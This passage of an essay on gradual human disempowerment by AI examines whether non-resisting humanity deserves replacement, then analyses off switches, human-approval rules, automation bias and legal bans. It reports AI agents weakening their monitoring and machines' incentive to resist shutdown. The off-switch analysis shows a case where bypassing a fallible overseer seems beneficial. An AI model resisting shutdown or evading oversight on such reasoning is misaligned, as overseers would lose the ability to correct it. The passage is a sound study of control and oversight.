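Critics also doubt that people have had any say so far. *Obsolete*, a newsletter about the AI race, argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a democratic process would start with whether to build such machines at all, and that nobody voted to build them. An OpenAI employee known online as roon, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but organisations tend to hasten advanced AI whatever their original goals. Ball describes the same pressure on companies in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*.

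Nobody in that process compares the machines with humanity and judges them better. The machines that take over are the ones that helped firms beat their competitors, and they may or may not be conscious, happy or kind. Shiller's argument does not support such a succession, because it applies only to creatures that people have good reason to think will have better lives, and only if the change requires little sacrifice from the living. Faggella's condition also excludes it. A convinced successionist should want to prevent gradual disempowerment, or at least to delay it until people can tell what kind of successor they would get.

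A succession by choice would be quite different, and would probably never be complete. Suppose that 99% of eight billion people chose artificial children and the other 80 million went on having human ones. If most of their descendants shared their preference, and their numbers doubled every 50 years, there would be about ten billion people again after 350 years. Humanity would die out only if practically everyone in every generation made the same choice, or if something stopped the rest from raising children. Prices alone would be enough to stop them if machines could always pay more for land and food. Joining people with machines might count as another kind of succession. Sam Altman presented it in 2017 as the alternative to fading away, according to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*.

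## Whether a humanity that did not resist would deserve its fate

Some people would not feel sorry for a humanity that let machines replace it, even if they thought the machines were no better. They may think people who saw the danger and did nothing, or who had spent centuries mistreating weaker animals, would deserve to be replaced.

Desert is what someone is owed, good or bad, because of what they are or have done. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg set out its structure in 1970. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* explains, a claim about desert involves someone who deserves, something they deserve, and a fact about them that justifies it. A student might deserve a high grade because she wrote an excellent essay, but not because her neighbour wrote one. Many philosophers add that people must be responsible for whatever makes them deserving. One exception is that diners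 who fall ill from a restaurant's spoiled food deserve compensation, though they did nothing to earn it. But the usual exceptions concern help or redress for victims, and give no reason to think that anyone deserves a penalty for something beyond their control.

A fact about someone can be a reason to harm them without making them deserve it. If jailing an innocent man would prevent a riot, it would do some good, but he still wouldn't deserve prison. Likewise, if machines would have better lives than people, that may be a reason for people to make way for them, but it doesn't mean people deserve to be replaced.

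Feinberg accepted that things other than persons can deserve something. A beautiful old city, for example, may deserve to be preserved. So it makes sense to ask what humanity as a whole deserves. Anyone who says it deserves to be replaced has to name the fact that would justify this, and the most likely candidates are negligence, consent and past wrongdoing.

### Bystanders

A humanity that did not resist could be accused of negligence. Warnings go back to Butler, and most American adults think AI is developing too fast, yet very few of them joined the national walkout of October 2026. Governments and employers still need people, so votes and strikes still work. If people lose their influence without ever using it, they alone seem responsible for the loss.

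The American philosopher Virginia Held argued in "Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?" (1970) that a collection of people can be to blame for failing to act even if, like humanity, it is not an organisation and has no means of making decisions. She imagined strangers in a subway car who watch one man attack another. Two or more of them could very probably subdue the attacker without serious injury to themselves, but nobody moves. Held thought people would rightly blame the passengers for failing to act as a group, although they had not been a group before the attack.

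Held set two conditions, which Doan quotes in *Collective Inaction and Collective Epistemic Agency*. The right action must be "obvious to the reasonable person", and its expected result must be clearly good. She also considered politics, where someone may be sure that things must change but not know how. She suggested that he may then be responsible for his group's failure to turn itself into one that can decide. This is the most serious version of the charge against humanity, because it requires only that people saw they had to organise to look for an answer, not that anyone knew how to prevent gradual disempowerment.

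What is obvious can depend on a person's vantage point. CounterPunch's *Collective Responsibility and Our Moral Compass* (2021) applies Held's reasoning to a sexual assault on a train near Philadelphia, in which police said passengers watched and did nothing. The victim plainly needed help, the attacker had no visible weapon, and anyone could have phoned the police. But the county's district attorney disputed that account the same month, saying that people had been getting on and off at every stop and might not have understood what they saw.

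Gradual disempowerment is much harder to recognise than an assault. Some well-informed people, including Tom Davidson, doubt that the danger is large. Those who take it more seriously disagree about whether to tax AI, slow it down, ban some uses of it or give everyone a share in the profits. No measure was obviously right in 2026. The need to organise was more obvious, at least to people who had followed the argument, but most people had never heard it.

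Doan thinks it is a mistake to excuse people for this reason. He takes his example from the last episode of the American sitcom *Seinfeld*, in which four friends joke while a man is robbed and go to prison for not helping. Doan imagines the same friends outside a diner, worrying about climate change while living in ways that contribute to it. An acquaintance complains to a policeman that they aren't doing anything, and the policeman asks what they aren't doing. On Held's conditions, the policeman is right to let them go. Doan objects that these conditions excuse people whenever a problem has no ready-made solution, and that the worst problems rarely have one.

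This objection is good if the purpose of holding people to account is to get them to act, but much weaker if the purpose is to decide what they deserve. A teacher can reasonably tell a class to keep working on a problem that nobody has solved, but it would be unfair to fail the students for not solving it.

People must also be able to act together, and to do so without sacrificing more than they can bear. Held assumed both in the subway example, but Schwenkenbecher (2014), in *Joint Moral Duties*, makes them conditions. She argues that strangers have a duty to act jointly only if doing so is fairly easy, it is clear what each must do, and nobody has to make a sacrifice out of proportion to the good it would achieve. She thinks the citizens of the industrialised countries have rather little ability to act jointly. She also excuses anyone who has good reason to believe that too few others will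 join in, an excuse that many people who stayed at home on the day of a march could give.

Personal sacrifice is a weaker excuse for not resisting. Schwenkenbecher weighs each person's sacrifice separately against what is at stake, and an evening at a meeting is trivial compared with the future of humanity. Most people in rich democracies could give up that much. A clerk who would lose her job for joining a union has a better excuse, as does a citizen of a police state.

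Held thought that if a collection of people is responsible for not acting, every member is, though perhaps in very different proportions. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, objects with the example of a passenger who sees an attack, phones the police and begs the other passengers to help her stop it, but they all avoid her eye. The passengers, including her, have failed to act as a group, yet it would be absurd to give her even a small share of the blame. Schmid accepts that the passengers failed together but blames those who refused to help.

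By this reasoning, the nurses and students who joined the walkout would not deserve whatever the people who ignored it deserve. Roberts, in *Delivering the Deadly Blow*, asks for even less, arguing that a person escapes a group's blame by being a minimally decent Samaritan, someone who does the least that decency requires. Humanity includes many people who have done that much. Lewis (1948), in *Collective Responsibility*, would have rejected the idea of shared guilt, since he held that no one can be responsible for another person's conduct.

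Competition might even leave no individual to blame. Schmid discusses an example by the philosopher Sara Rachel Chant, in which three people hold one another at gunpoint within sight of a child dying of thirst. They have enough water between them to save the child, but if anyone lowers a gun, someone may get shot. Chant concludes that the three are responsible as a collection, although none is responsible individually. The owner of Hammer Co. is in a similar position, because he can't keep his staff unless his competitors keep theirs. If Chant is right, the hammer industry could be responsible for replacing its workers without any employer deserving to suffer for it.

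Held's argument was not about desert. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, notes that Held mentioned "deserves blame" as a possible condition of responsibility but chose not to use it. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö goes further, arguing that it can be fair to punish a collective simply for having caused a disaster. He compares this to strict liability, the legal rule that can make a manufacturer pay for damage from an unsafe product even if the firm was not at fault. Petersson replies that strict liability is meant mainly to compensate victims and prevent accidents, and that guilt is deliberately left out of it.

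Even when people really are careless, they don't deserve whatever happens as a result. A man who falls asleep with a lit cigarette may be to blame for the fire, but he doesn't deserve to burn to death, and the fire brigade should still try to rescue him.

### Silence and consent

People who don't resist may have consented to what happens, and consent can make an otherwise wrong act permissible. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) gives the examples of a guest who takes home an ornament his host offered him and a surgeon who performs a risky operation the patient chose. The host doesn't deserve to lose the ornament, but she has no grounds to complain of theft. Likewise, if humanity consented to its replacement, it might not deserve the result, but nobody would have wronged it.

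Hardly anyone has expressly agreed to give up humanity's influence, so the argument has to rely on tacit consent. Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) gives the classic account, in which anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws, even if he only lodges there for a week or travels freely on the highway. A modern follower of Locke might say that customers who buy the cheapest hammer or let an AI assistant answer their letters accept the terms of the machine economy by enjoying its benefits.

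But Locke limited tacit consent in ways that make it useless for this purpose. The obligation lasts only as long as the enjoyment, so a man who has given only tacit consent may sell his land and join another commonwealth. Living quietly under a country's laws doesn't make him a permanent member of it, because only an express promise can do that. And a father can't bind his children by any agreement. Locke thought a majority could bind everyone who had joined a political community, so an actual vote to hand power to machines might bind those who voted against it. But it would not bind anyone born later, and permanent disempowerment would take away their choice too.

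Hume rejected this argument in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He thought a man could consent tacitly only if he believed that the matter depended on his choice. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages can't really choose to leave his country. Saying that he consents to its government by staying is like saying that a man consents to the captain's authority by remaining on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he jumped off. An accountant whose whole profession has adopted AI is in much the same position, because she can't refuse to use it and still work as an accountant.

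Hume imagined a usurper whose soldiers are so well disciplined that for ten or twelve years nobody rebels or even murmurs. When the rightful prince returns with a foreign army, the people greet him with joy, which shows that they had not consented to the usurper's rule by staying silent. Hume explained that a usurper's opponents, and even his agents, may all want him to fall without knowing that the others do. A lack of organised resistance is therefore very weak evidence that people agree with what is happening to them.

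Hume's objection doesn't cover every case. He conceded that a foreigner who settles in a country, knowing its laws beforehand, comes closest to giving real tacit consent. Someone who buys an AI assistant for her own amusement, with a dozen alternatives and no pressure from an employer, is rather like that foreigner, but she consents only to the assistant. Suppose a patient lets a nurse take half a litre of blood, and nine other nurses then each get the same permission without mentioning their colleagues. The patient never agreed to lose five litres, which is about all the blood he has. Similarly, someone who accepts each small handover to a machine has not agreed to lose control.

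The sixteenth-century French writer La Boétie took a much harsher view of people who submit. In *The Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, he was astonished that multitudes put up with plunder and cruelty when no army forced them to. He argued that a tyrant has only the power his subjects lend him, so they could bring him down without violence by refusing to serve. Harry Kurz, who translated the essay, concluded from this in his 1942 introduction that such people deserve their tyrant, writing that Rome "was worthy of her Nero".

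La Boétie's essay gives a good reason not to conclude that people who fail to resist deserve their fate. He observed that people at first submit under force, but those born later obey without regret because they have never known anything else. They can hardly deserve their condition for not missing a freedom no one has shown them. His remedy, refusing to serve, would also stop working once machines did the tasks that rulers need people for. If his reproach applies to anyone, it applies to people who can still refuse and know what they would lose.

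Later generations might sincerely say that they were happy with the arrangement. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster named this problem after Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster argues that a blind mechanism changes the fox's wants without his awareness. If wants could adapt without limit, people would be satisfied however they were treated, and the contentment of a population under machine rule would be no evidence that the handover had been acceptable.

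Not every preference that people have adapted to their circumstances should be dismissed. Everyone's options are limited, and most people learn to like some of what they can get. If that cancelled consent, nobody could consent to much. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, begins from the view that consent is extremely important and also often suspicious. One rough test is to offer people the option they lacked and see whether they still refuse it. If a woman has lived in both the city and the country, and could move back to the city tomorrow, we can believe her when she says she prefers the country. People who had lost the skills and institutions they needed to govern themselves could not be tested this way, because no one could offer them self-government again.

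### What people have done to animals

Humans kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, and keep a large share of them in conditions that cause great suffering. In *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, the philosopher May (2018) adds the animals that people harm by changing the climate and taking over wild land. He sees no reason to think any of this will diminish.

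May accepts that the world would lose a great deal without people, including art, science and a kind of wonder that few if any other animals can feel. But he thinks it would be wrong to sacrifice even one innocent human life to save the works of Shakespeare. If people won't trade even a few lives for their culture, he argues, they can't use that culture to justify so much animal suffering, unless animals matter enormously less than people. He tentatively concludes that human extinction would be a tragedy and might also be a good thing.

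The South African philosopher David Benatar (2015) makes a related argument in *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism*, that people have a presumptive duty not to create new members of a species that causes vast amounts of harm. He thinks humans are such a species, and that other considerations very rarely override the duty.

Neither argument is about whether humans deserve to die out, a question May expressly sets aside. His later book on the subject, which he summarises in *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race*, begins with a couple who discover that the child they are planning will cause irreparable harm. They would have a strong reason not to conceive the child, but that reason is to prevent harm, since the child has done nothing and so can't deserve anything yet. Benatar's case for human extinction rests mainly on the harm of being born and, as Crooked Timber's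 *Better Never to Have Been* (2008) explains, allows only morally permissible means, such as having no children. He rules out murder and forced abortion, and he doesn't list pricing people out of food and land as permissible.

One argument that does concern desert is that people treat animals as they do because people are cleverer and stronger, so they can't complain when something cleverer and stronger applies the same rule to them. This has some force against a person who defends factory farming on those grounds, because he would be a hypocrite to object. But his hypocrisy doesn't make the rule a good one. A slave trader who is captured and sold has little standing to protest, yet his captors still do wrong, and so does anyone who enslaves his daughter. If it is wrong to treat chickens as mere material, it is also wrong to treat people that way.

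It also matters who did the wrong. *Desert Holistic and Individualistic* (Hurka, 2014) describes a kind of moral desert that depends on combinations of states within a single life. A cruel man's suffering can be fitting because the cruelty and the suffering are both his. If the owner of a battery farm dies rich in 2030, and a girl born in 2060 can't afford to eat, no single life contains both the wrong and the penalty. Calling them both "humanity" makes it look as though one person did wrong and was then punished.

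In reply to May, Current Affairs' *Against Human Extinction* (2018) asks why people shouldn't just stop destroying the world. May answers that they show no sign of stopping. He could be right, but replacement by machines might not help animals either. A machine economy that outbid people for land and water would also outbid anyone who wanted to keep that land and water for wildlife. In Critch's story of the production web, the firms eventually use up the oxygen, which would kill animals as well as people.

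### Who would pay, and how much

Gradual disempowerment would mostly harm people who had no chance to prevent it, so it would make little sense as a punishment. Suppose organising could still work until 2040, and people begin to go without basic necessities in 2090. Anyone who was an adult in 2040 would then be at least 68. Everybody younger would suffer for a failure that happened when they were children or before they were born. About two billion people alive today are under 15, and billions of adults live in countries with no leading AI company and little influence over the countries that have one.

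A group can sometimes owe a debt that most of its members did nothing to incur. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* sets out Feinberg's classification, in which a whole group may be liable even though not all of its members are at fault. For example, a government may compensate the victims of an earlier government with taxes paid by people who were not yet born when the harm was done. In the same way, future people might owe the surviving animals better treatment and some of their land back. But owing that debt would not make future people deserve to suffer, just as the taxpayers don't deserve to suffer for what the earlier government did.

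The penalty would also be far too large even for people who were negligent. Doan notes that by 1998 several European countries and ten American states required bystanders by law to help in an emergency, and that the penalties for failing to do so are typically minor. A person who never went to a meeting about AI might deserve a reproach, but she doesn't deserve to permanently lose all say in how she lives, let alone her food. A few people, such as an executive who understood the danger and hid it from the public, may deserve much more, but their guilt doesn't make everybody else guilty.

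On most views, nobody deserves punishment for an offence before committing it, and in December 2026 humanity had not yet failed to resist. Held's argument is more useful as a guide to what people should do while they still have time. According to Schwenkenbecher, people should each find out whether enough others are ready to act with them. If so, they should do their part until it is clear that the job is done or that too few people are helping. If not, they should work to make joint action possible or do whatever else would help, whichever is more likely to succeed.

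That leaves most people with a modest duty, which doesn't commit them to a particular policy or to giving up AI. The duty is much more demanding for legislators, union leaders and company directors, who already belong to bodies that can make decisions and so can't plead that they had no way to act together. It would end once strikes and votes no longer affected anything, because nobody can have a duty to do what they can't do. People would then be blameless for not using them.

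## Off switches, human approval and bans

An off switch could protect people even after strikes and votes had stopped working, as long as the machine didn't interfere with the switch and people could cope without the machine.

### The off-switch game

A machine with nearly any goal has an incentive to resist shutdown, because it can't reach the goal while it is off. Even without a survival instinct, a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee improves its chances by disabling its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for a design that would remove this incentive.

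The imaginary machine tries to do whatever is best for one person, but it isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, which gives her no chance to stop it. It can tell her the plan and wait for her to allow it or press the off switch. Or it can turn itself off, which is assigned a value of zero. The person and the machine can also stand for humanity and all its AI systems.

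Suppose an action is worth +10 to the machine's overseer with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If she can always tell a good action from a bad one, she will allow the good one and stop the bad one, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The machine therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone, even though the action is probably good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person is never worse than acting at once, and is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes.

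Real people make mistakes. If she decides by tossing a coin, half of the actions go ahead, good and bad alike, and waiting is worth only 2. If she is right with probability q, waiting is worth 8q − 4(1 − q), or 12q − 4, which is more than the 4 from acting without asking her only if q is greater than two thirds. If she is right less often than that, the machine has a reason to bypass her for her own good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the child an off switch.

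The two-thirds figure assumes that she is equally likely to misjudge good and bad actions. In the published model, she makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, which makes it safer to wait for her.

The standard she has to meet rises as the machine improves. If the action is good with probability 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.7, and waiting is better only if she is right more than 98% of the time. A machine that grew more reliable while people lost their skills would have less and less reason to wait for them. Designers could make the machine less certain, but a very uncertain machine is not much use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the balance gets harder to strike as the machine has more actions available.

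The result also assumes that there is only one decision and that the person is the machine's only source of information about what she wants. If the machine could find out in some other way, it might disable the switch, learn what she wants and then decide. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites later work by Garber and colleagues in which a machine that shares the person's interests may still resist shutdown because it has information that she lacks.

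Most importantly, the machine must really aim at what is good for the human and accept that it might be wrong about that. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that if a machine treats its goal as settled, human override is a setback for it, whatever the goal is. The paper accepts the off-switch result as the strongest reply to this argument. It also discusses Paul Christiano's proposal to reward machines for deference during training and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown. This could work well in situations that resemble the training and fail in others.

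The leading AI systems of 2026 are not built like the machine in the game. Developers train them to behave well, but can't reliably tell what a system is aiming at or how sure it is. Some recent AI agents have weakened the monitoring their developers placed on them.

### What it costs to press the switch

In the example, the person loses nothing by stopping the machine. That is reasonable for a coffee robot, but not for a system that runs a country's payments. Suppose that she is a perfect judge and the machine always obeys her, but that stopping it means losing services worth C to her. She will then stop a bad action only if C is less than 20. Compared with having no switch, the switch is worth 0.2 × (20 − C) to her, which is 4 if C is 0, 1 if C is 15, and nothing if C is 20 or more. If C is above 20, she knowingly lets the machine do harm, although the switch still works.

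A real failure gives an idea of the disruption a shutdown could cause. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, fewer than 1% of those running Windows. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, even though engineers had a fix within hours and staff could still do some of the work by hand. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that if people had lost the skills that AI agents had taken over, "there's no human you can point to who can fix it."

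A country might leave a harmful system running even if turning it off would save more than it costs in the long run. If turning it off costs 50 immediately and saves 5 a year, the country takes ten years to break even, which is longer than most governments last.

In gradual disempowerment, there might be no obvious machine to turn off. The accounting software at Hammer Co. does its job well, and switching it off would only bankrupt the firm. The harm comes from thousands of such systems together, and turning them all off at once would stop the economy.

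*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which proposes a way to build AI systems that accept correction, cites a further requirement from Carey and Everitt that shutdown must not cause harm. Engineers can meet it for a single robot by having it put down what it is carrying and stand still, but a society can meet it only by keeping enough people able to do the work without AI.

### Rules that require a human overseer

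Under a rule of human approval, a machine's decision takes effect only after a person accepts it. This should be much less disruptive than an off switch, because the person can reject one bad decision without stopping the rest of the system.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that helps to select employees. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, the maker must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a button or something similar. The maker must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency of people checking a machine to accept its advice when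 it is wrong.

In most cases an overseer must be able to step in, but the decision can stand without her approval. The exception is software that identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on such a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police, border control and asylum authorities.

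None of this applied yet in December 2026. The rules for most high-risk uses were due to start that August, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It will cover systems already on the market by those dates only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private company that installs hiring software in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without meeting the standard, provided the software is not significantly redesigned.

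Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stress that officials can use their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that hardly any cite evidence that people can do what the rules require.

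Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions are the easiest to get round, because an agency can add a person who signs whatever the machine produces. Discretion is a more serious protection, but Green argues that people use it badly. London police officers who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, but they frequently do so to detain people it had recommended for release, and their overrides are harsher when the defendant is Black. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its answer can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it.

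Green also argues that oversight rules make bad systems acceptable and shift the blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the officers. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and police leaders had chosen to use it anyway. Green wants agencies to prove in writing that an algorithm is suitable and that the planned human checks work, and then to get public approval before using it.

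Most of Green's evidence is about whether overseers improve decisions, whereas gradual disempowerment is about people losing the power to make them. A judge who wrongly overrules an accurate prediction makes a worse decision but still has that power. Green also points out that governments contradict themselves when they adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than officials, then ask the same officials to catch the algorithms' mistakes. This matters for disempowerment because the case for removing the officials gets stronger if the software keeps improving.

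### Automation bias among experts

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 paper in *Radiology* by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested whether experience protects people from automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms and graded how suspicious they looked on a standard scale. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested grade from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

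| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment probably overstates the problem in hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that it used no real AI system. A tool that was wrong in 30% of cases would probably not be used for long. The figures also compare results after correct suggestions with results after wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so part of the gap comes from correct suggestions helping readers.

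The value of such a checker depends on how much harm the machine's errors do. Suppose a system grades 95% of mammograms correctly and very experienced radiologists check it with the same success rates as in the experiment. Their grades would be right about 80% of the time, so a hospital that counted only correct grades would do better without them. In the off-switch example, a bad action does twice as much harm as a good one does good. If the person holding the switch erred at the same rates as these radiologists, waiting for her would be worth 4.4, slightly more than the 4 from acting at once. Waiting for someone with the inexperienced group's error rates would be worth only 3.2.

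*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study from 2025, is more encouraging about experts. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked a bulging blood vessel that wasn't there, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings.

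The effort a correction takes matters as well as experience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when doing so took extra work, and people who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer. An office worker approving a long queue of decisions is in a similar position, because she can accept one with a click but has to explain a refusal.

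The newest results concern AI agents, which produce finished work rather than suggestions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks missed. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

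Participants handed in 43 of 71 such tasks with the fault still there. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no difference. People who found the fault spent nearly 11 minutes on the task, against about six for those who missed it.

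Other tasks contained a fault that made the checks fail visibly. When a hidden fault came straight after one of these, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed the hidden fault in only 1 of 11. The samples are small, but alertness may fade after a single success. An overseer would have very little reason to stay alert with an agent that is right 99 times out of 100.

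### Making approval harder on purpose

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them. They start from an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operators are for the rare emergency when they have to take over. They add that companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate their agents. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training favours agents that write smooth summaries, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

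Mitchell and colleagues' main remedy is what Mitchell calls strategic friction. They want to put back some of the delays that software companies usually try to remove, at the points where judgement matters. An overseer might have to record her own decision before she sees the agent's, so that its answer can't influence hers. Before a risky step, the software might prompt her to say what evidence would change her mind, or show her several options instead of one to accept or refuse. Green, who is sceptical of most oversight, also reports that asking people for a preliminary decision can help.

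Mitchell and colleagues also propose measures that still work when the overseer isn't paying attention. An employer can plant known errors in the agent's work, and give anyone who misses them a break or more training. It can move people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and make sure that nobody who profits from an approval gives it. Some of these measures amount to workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer could use the results to judge staff instead of helping them.

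They expect some readers to reply that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent carries out a many-step plan while the user watches, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. They respond to the argument that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary by saying that nobody has yet demonstrated such systems.

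A more serious obstacle is that human scrutiny is expensive. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 decisions a day. Three minutes of real scrutiny for each would take 500 hours, the work of more than 60 people, and a competitor that skipped it would save their wages. Mitchell and colleagues suggest reserving people's attention for decisions that need human judgement. If those were 1% of the decisions, one person could review them in five hours. But someone has to choose the 1%, and if software does, people never see the decisions it leaves out. Users also seem to dislike systems that make them think harder. Mitchell and colleagues urge companies to adopt these measures, but few are likely to keep them up under competition unless the law requires every company to do the same.

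### Limits on what anyone may build

Off switches and human approval apply to systems that already exist. Governments could also stop companies from building the most powerful systems at all.

Controls on AI are easiest to apply to computer chips. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the advanced ones. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. The US Commerce Department enforces these restrictions, but smugglers can get round them by sending chips through a third country.

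Chip-level controls would build such limits into the hardware. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, proposed requiring exported chips to be able to confirm their location. Researchers have suggested going further, with chips that stop working unless the owner regularly obtains a new licence code. A regulator could then shut down a dangerous project by refusing the code. But chips sold earlier would lack this feature, owners might tamper with it, and a country that feared a shutdown would have a strong reason to make its own chips. Anyone who stole the regulator's keys might be able to shut down other people's computers. And once hospitals and power grids ran on licensed chips, switching them off would be so disruptive that the regulator would find it as hard as anyone else would.

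The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. It would take effect as soon as it became law, without waiting for any sign of danger. Large building sites are hard to hide, so a moratorium should be fairly easy to enforce in the United States. However, existing data centres would keep running, developers could build abroad, and Congress could end the moratorium by passing a weak safety law.

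The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026, would ban AI systems based on what they can do. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and the ban would cover any system that meets either one. The first is AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is AI capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity". The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator, which MeriTalk reports would be a cabinet-level agency, had rules and a process for reviewing models. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, adds that the United States would have to seek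 agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

The bill had not become law by December, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called its support unclear when Sanders announced it. Its definitions would also be hard to apply. The summary doesn't specify whether the ban would cover a system that matches an average adult at most mental tasks, or only one that matches the best specialists. If matching an average adult is enough, the ban might cover some systems already on sale in 2026. Regulators can test a model's abilities only after someone has trained it, so a ban based on abilities might apply too late.

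Neither definition fits gradual disempowerment well. Hammer Co. could replace its staff with one system that makes hammers, another that does the accounts and a third that deals with customers. None of them would match people across a broad range of tasks, and none could plan to disempower anyone, but the staff would still lose their jobs. The pause on advanced development might slow this kind of replacement more than the ban would.

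In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty that avoids the problem of testing by limiting the computation used in training. The treaty would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the limit by tracking chips and inspecting how their owners use them.

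A fixed limit on computation would weaken as training methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months. At that rate, after four years a developer could do with 10²⁴ operations what once took 64 times as many. The draft therefore also bans some research, which is much harder to detect than a large data centre. Countries can also leave a treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

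Even if every country obeyed such a treaty, some automation would continue. Firms could keep using the systems that existed when it took effect, and would probably take years to find all the jobs those systems can do. But a halt in development would make it more likely that some important jobs still needed people, who would keep some leverage as a result.

Governments had agreed on much less by the end of 2026. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to alert one another to serious incidents. Only a serious incident clearly obliges them to act, because they decide for themselves when testing is appropriate. The call sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk, so it would be hard to show that anyone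 had broken it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. The rules he asked for don't exist yet, so there is no trigger and nothing to enforce. Countries could miss the deadline or agree on something as loose as the Paris Call. A treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it, and the United States and China could each veto any attempt to enforce it through the Security Council.

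## Laws and institutions that keep people in power

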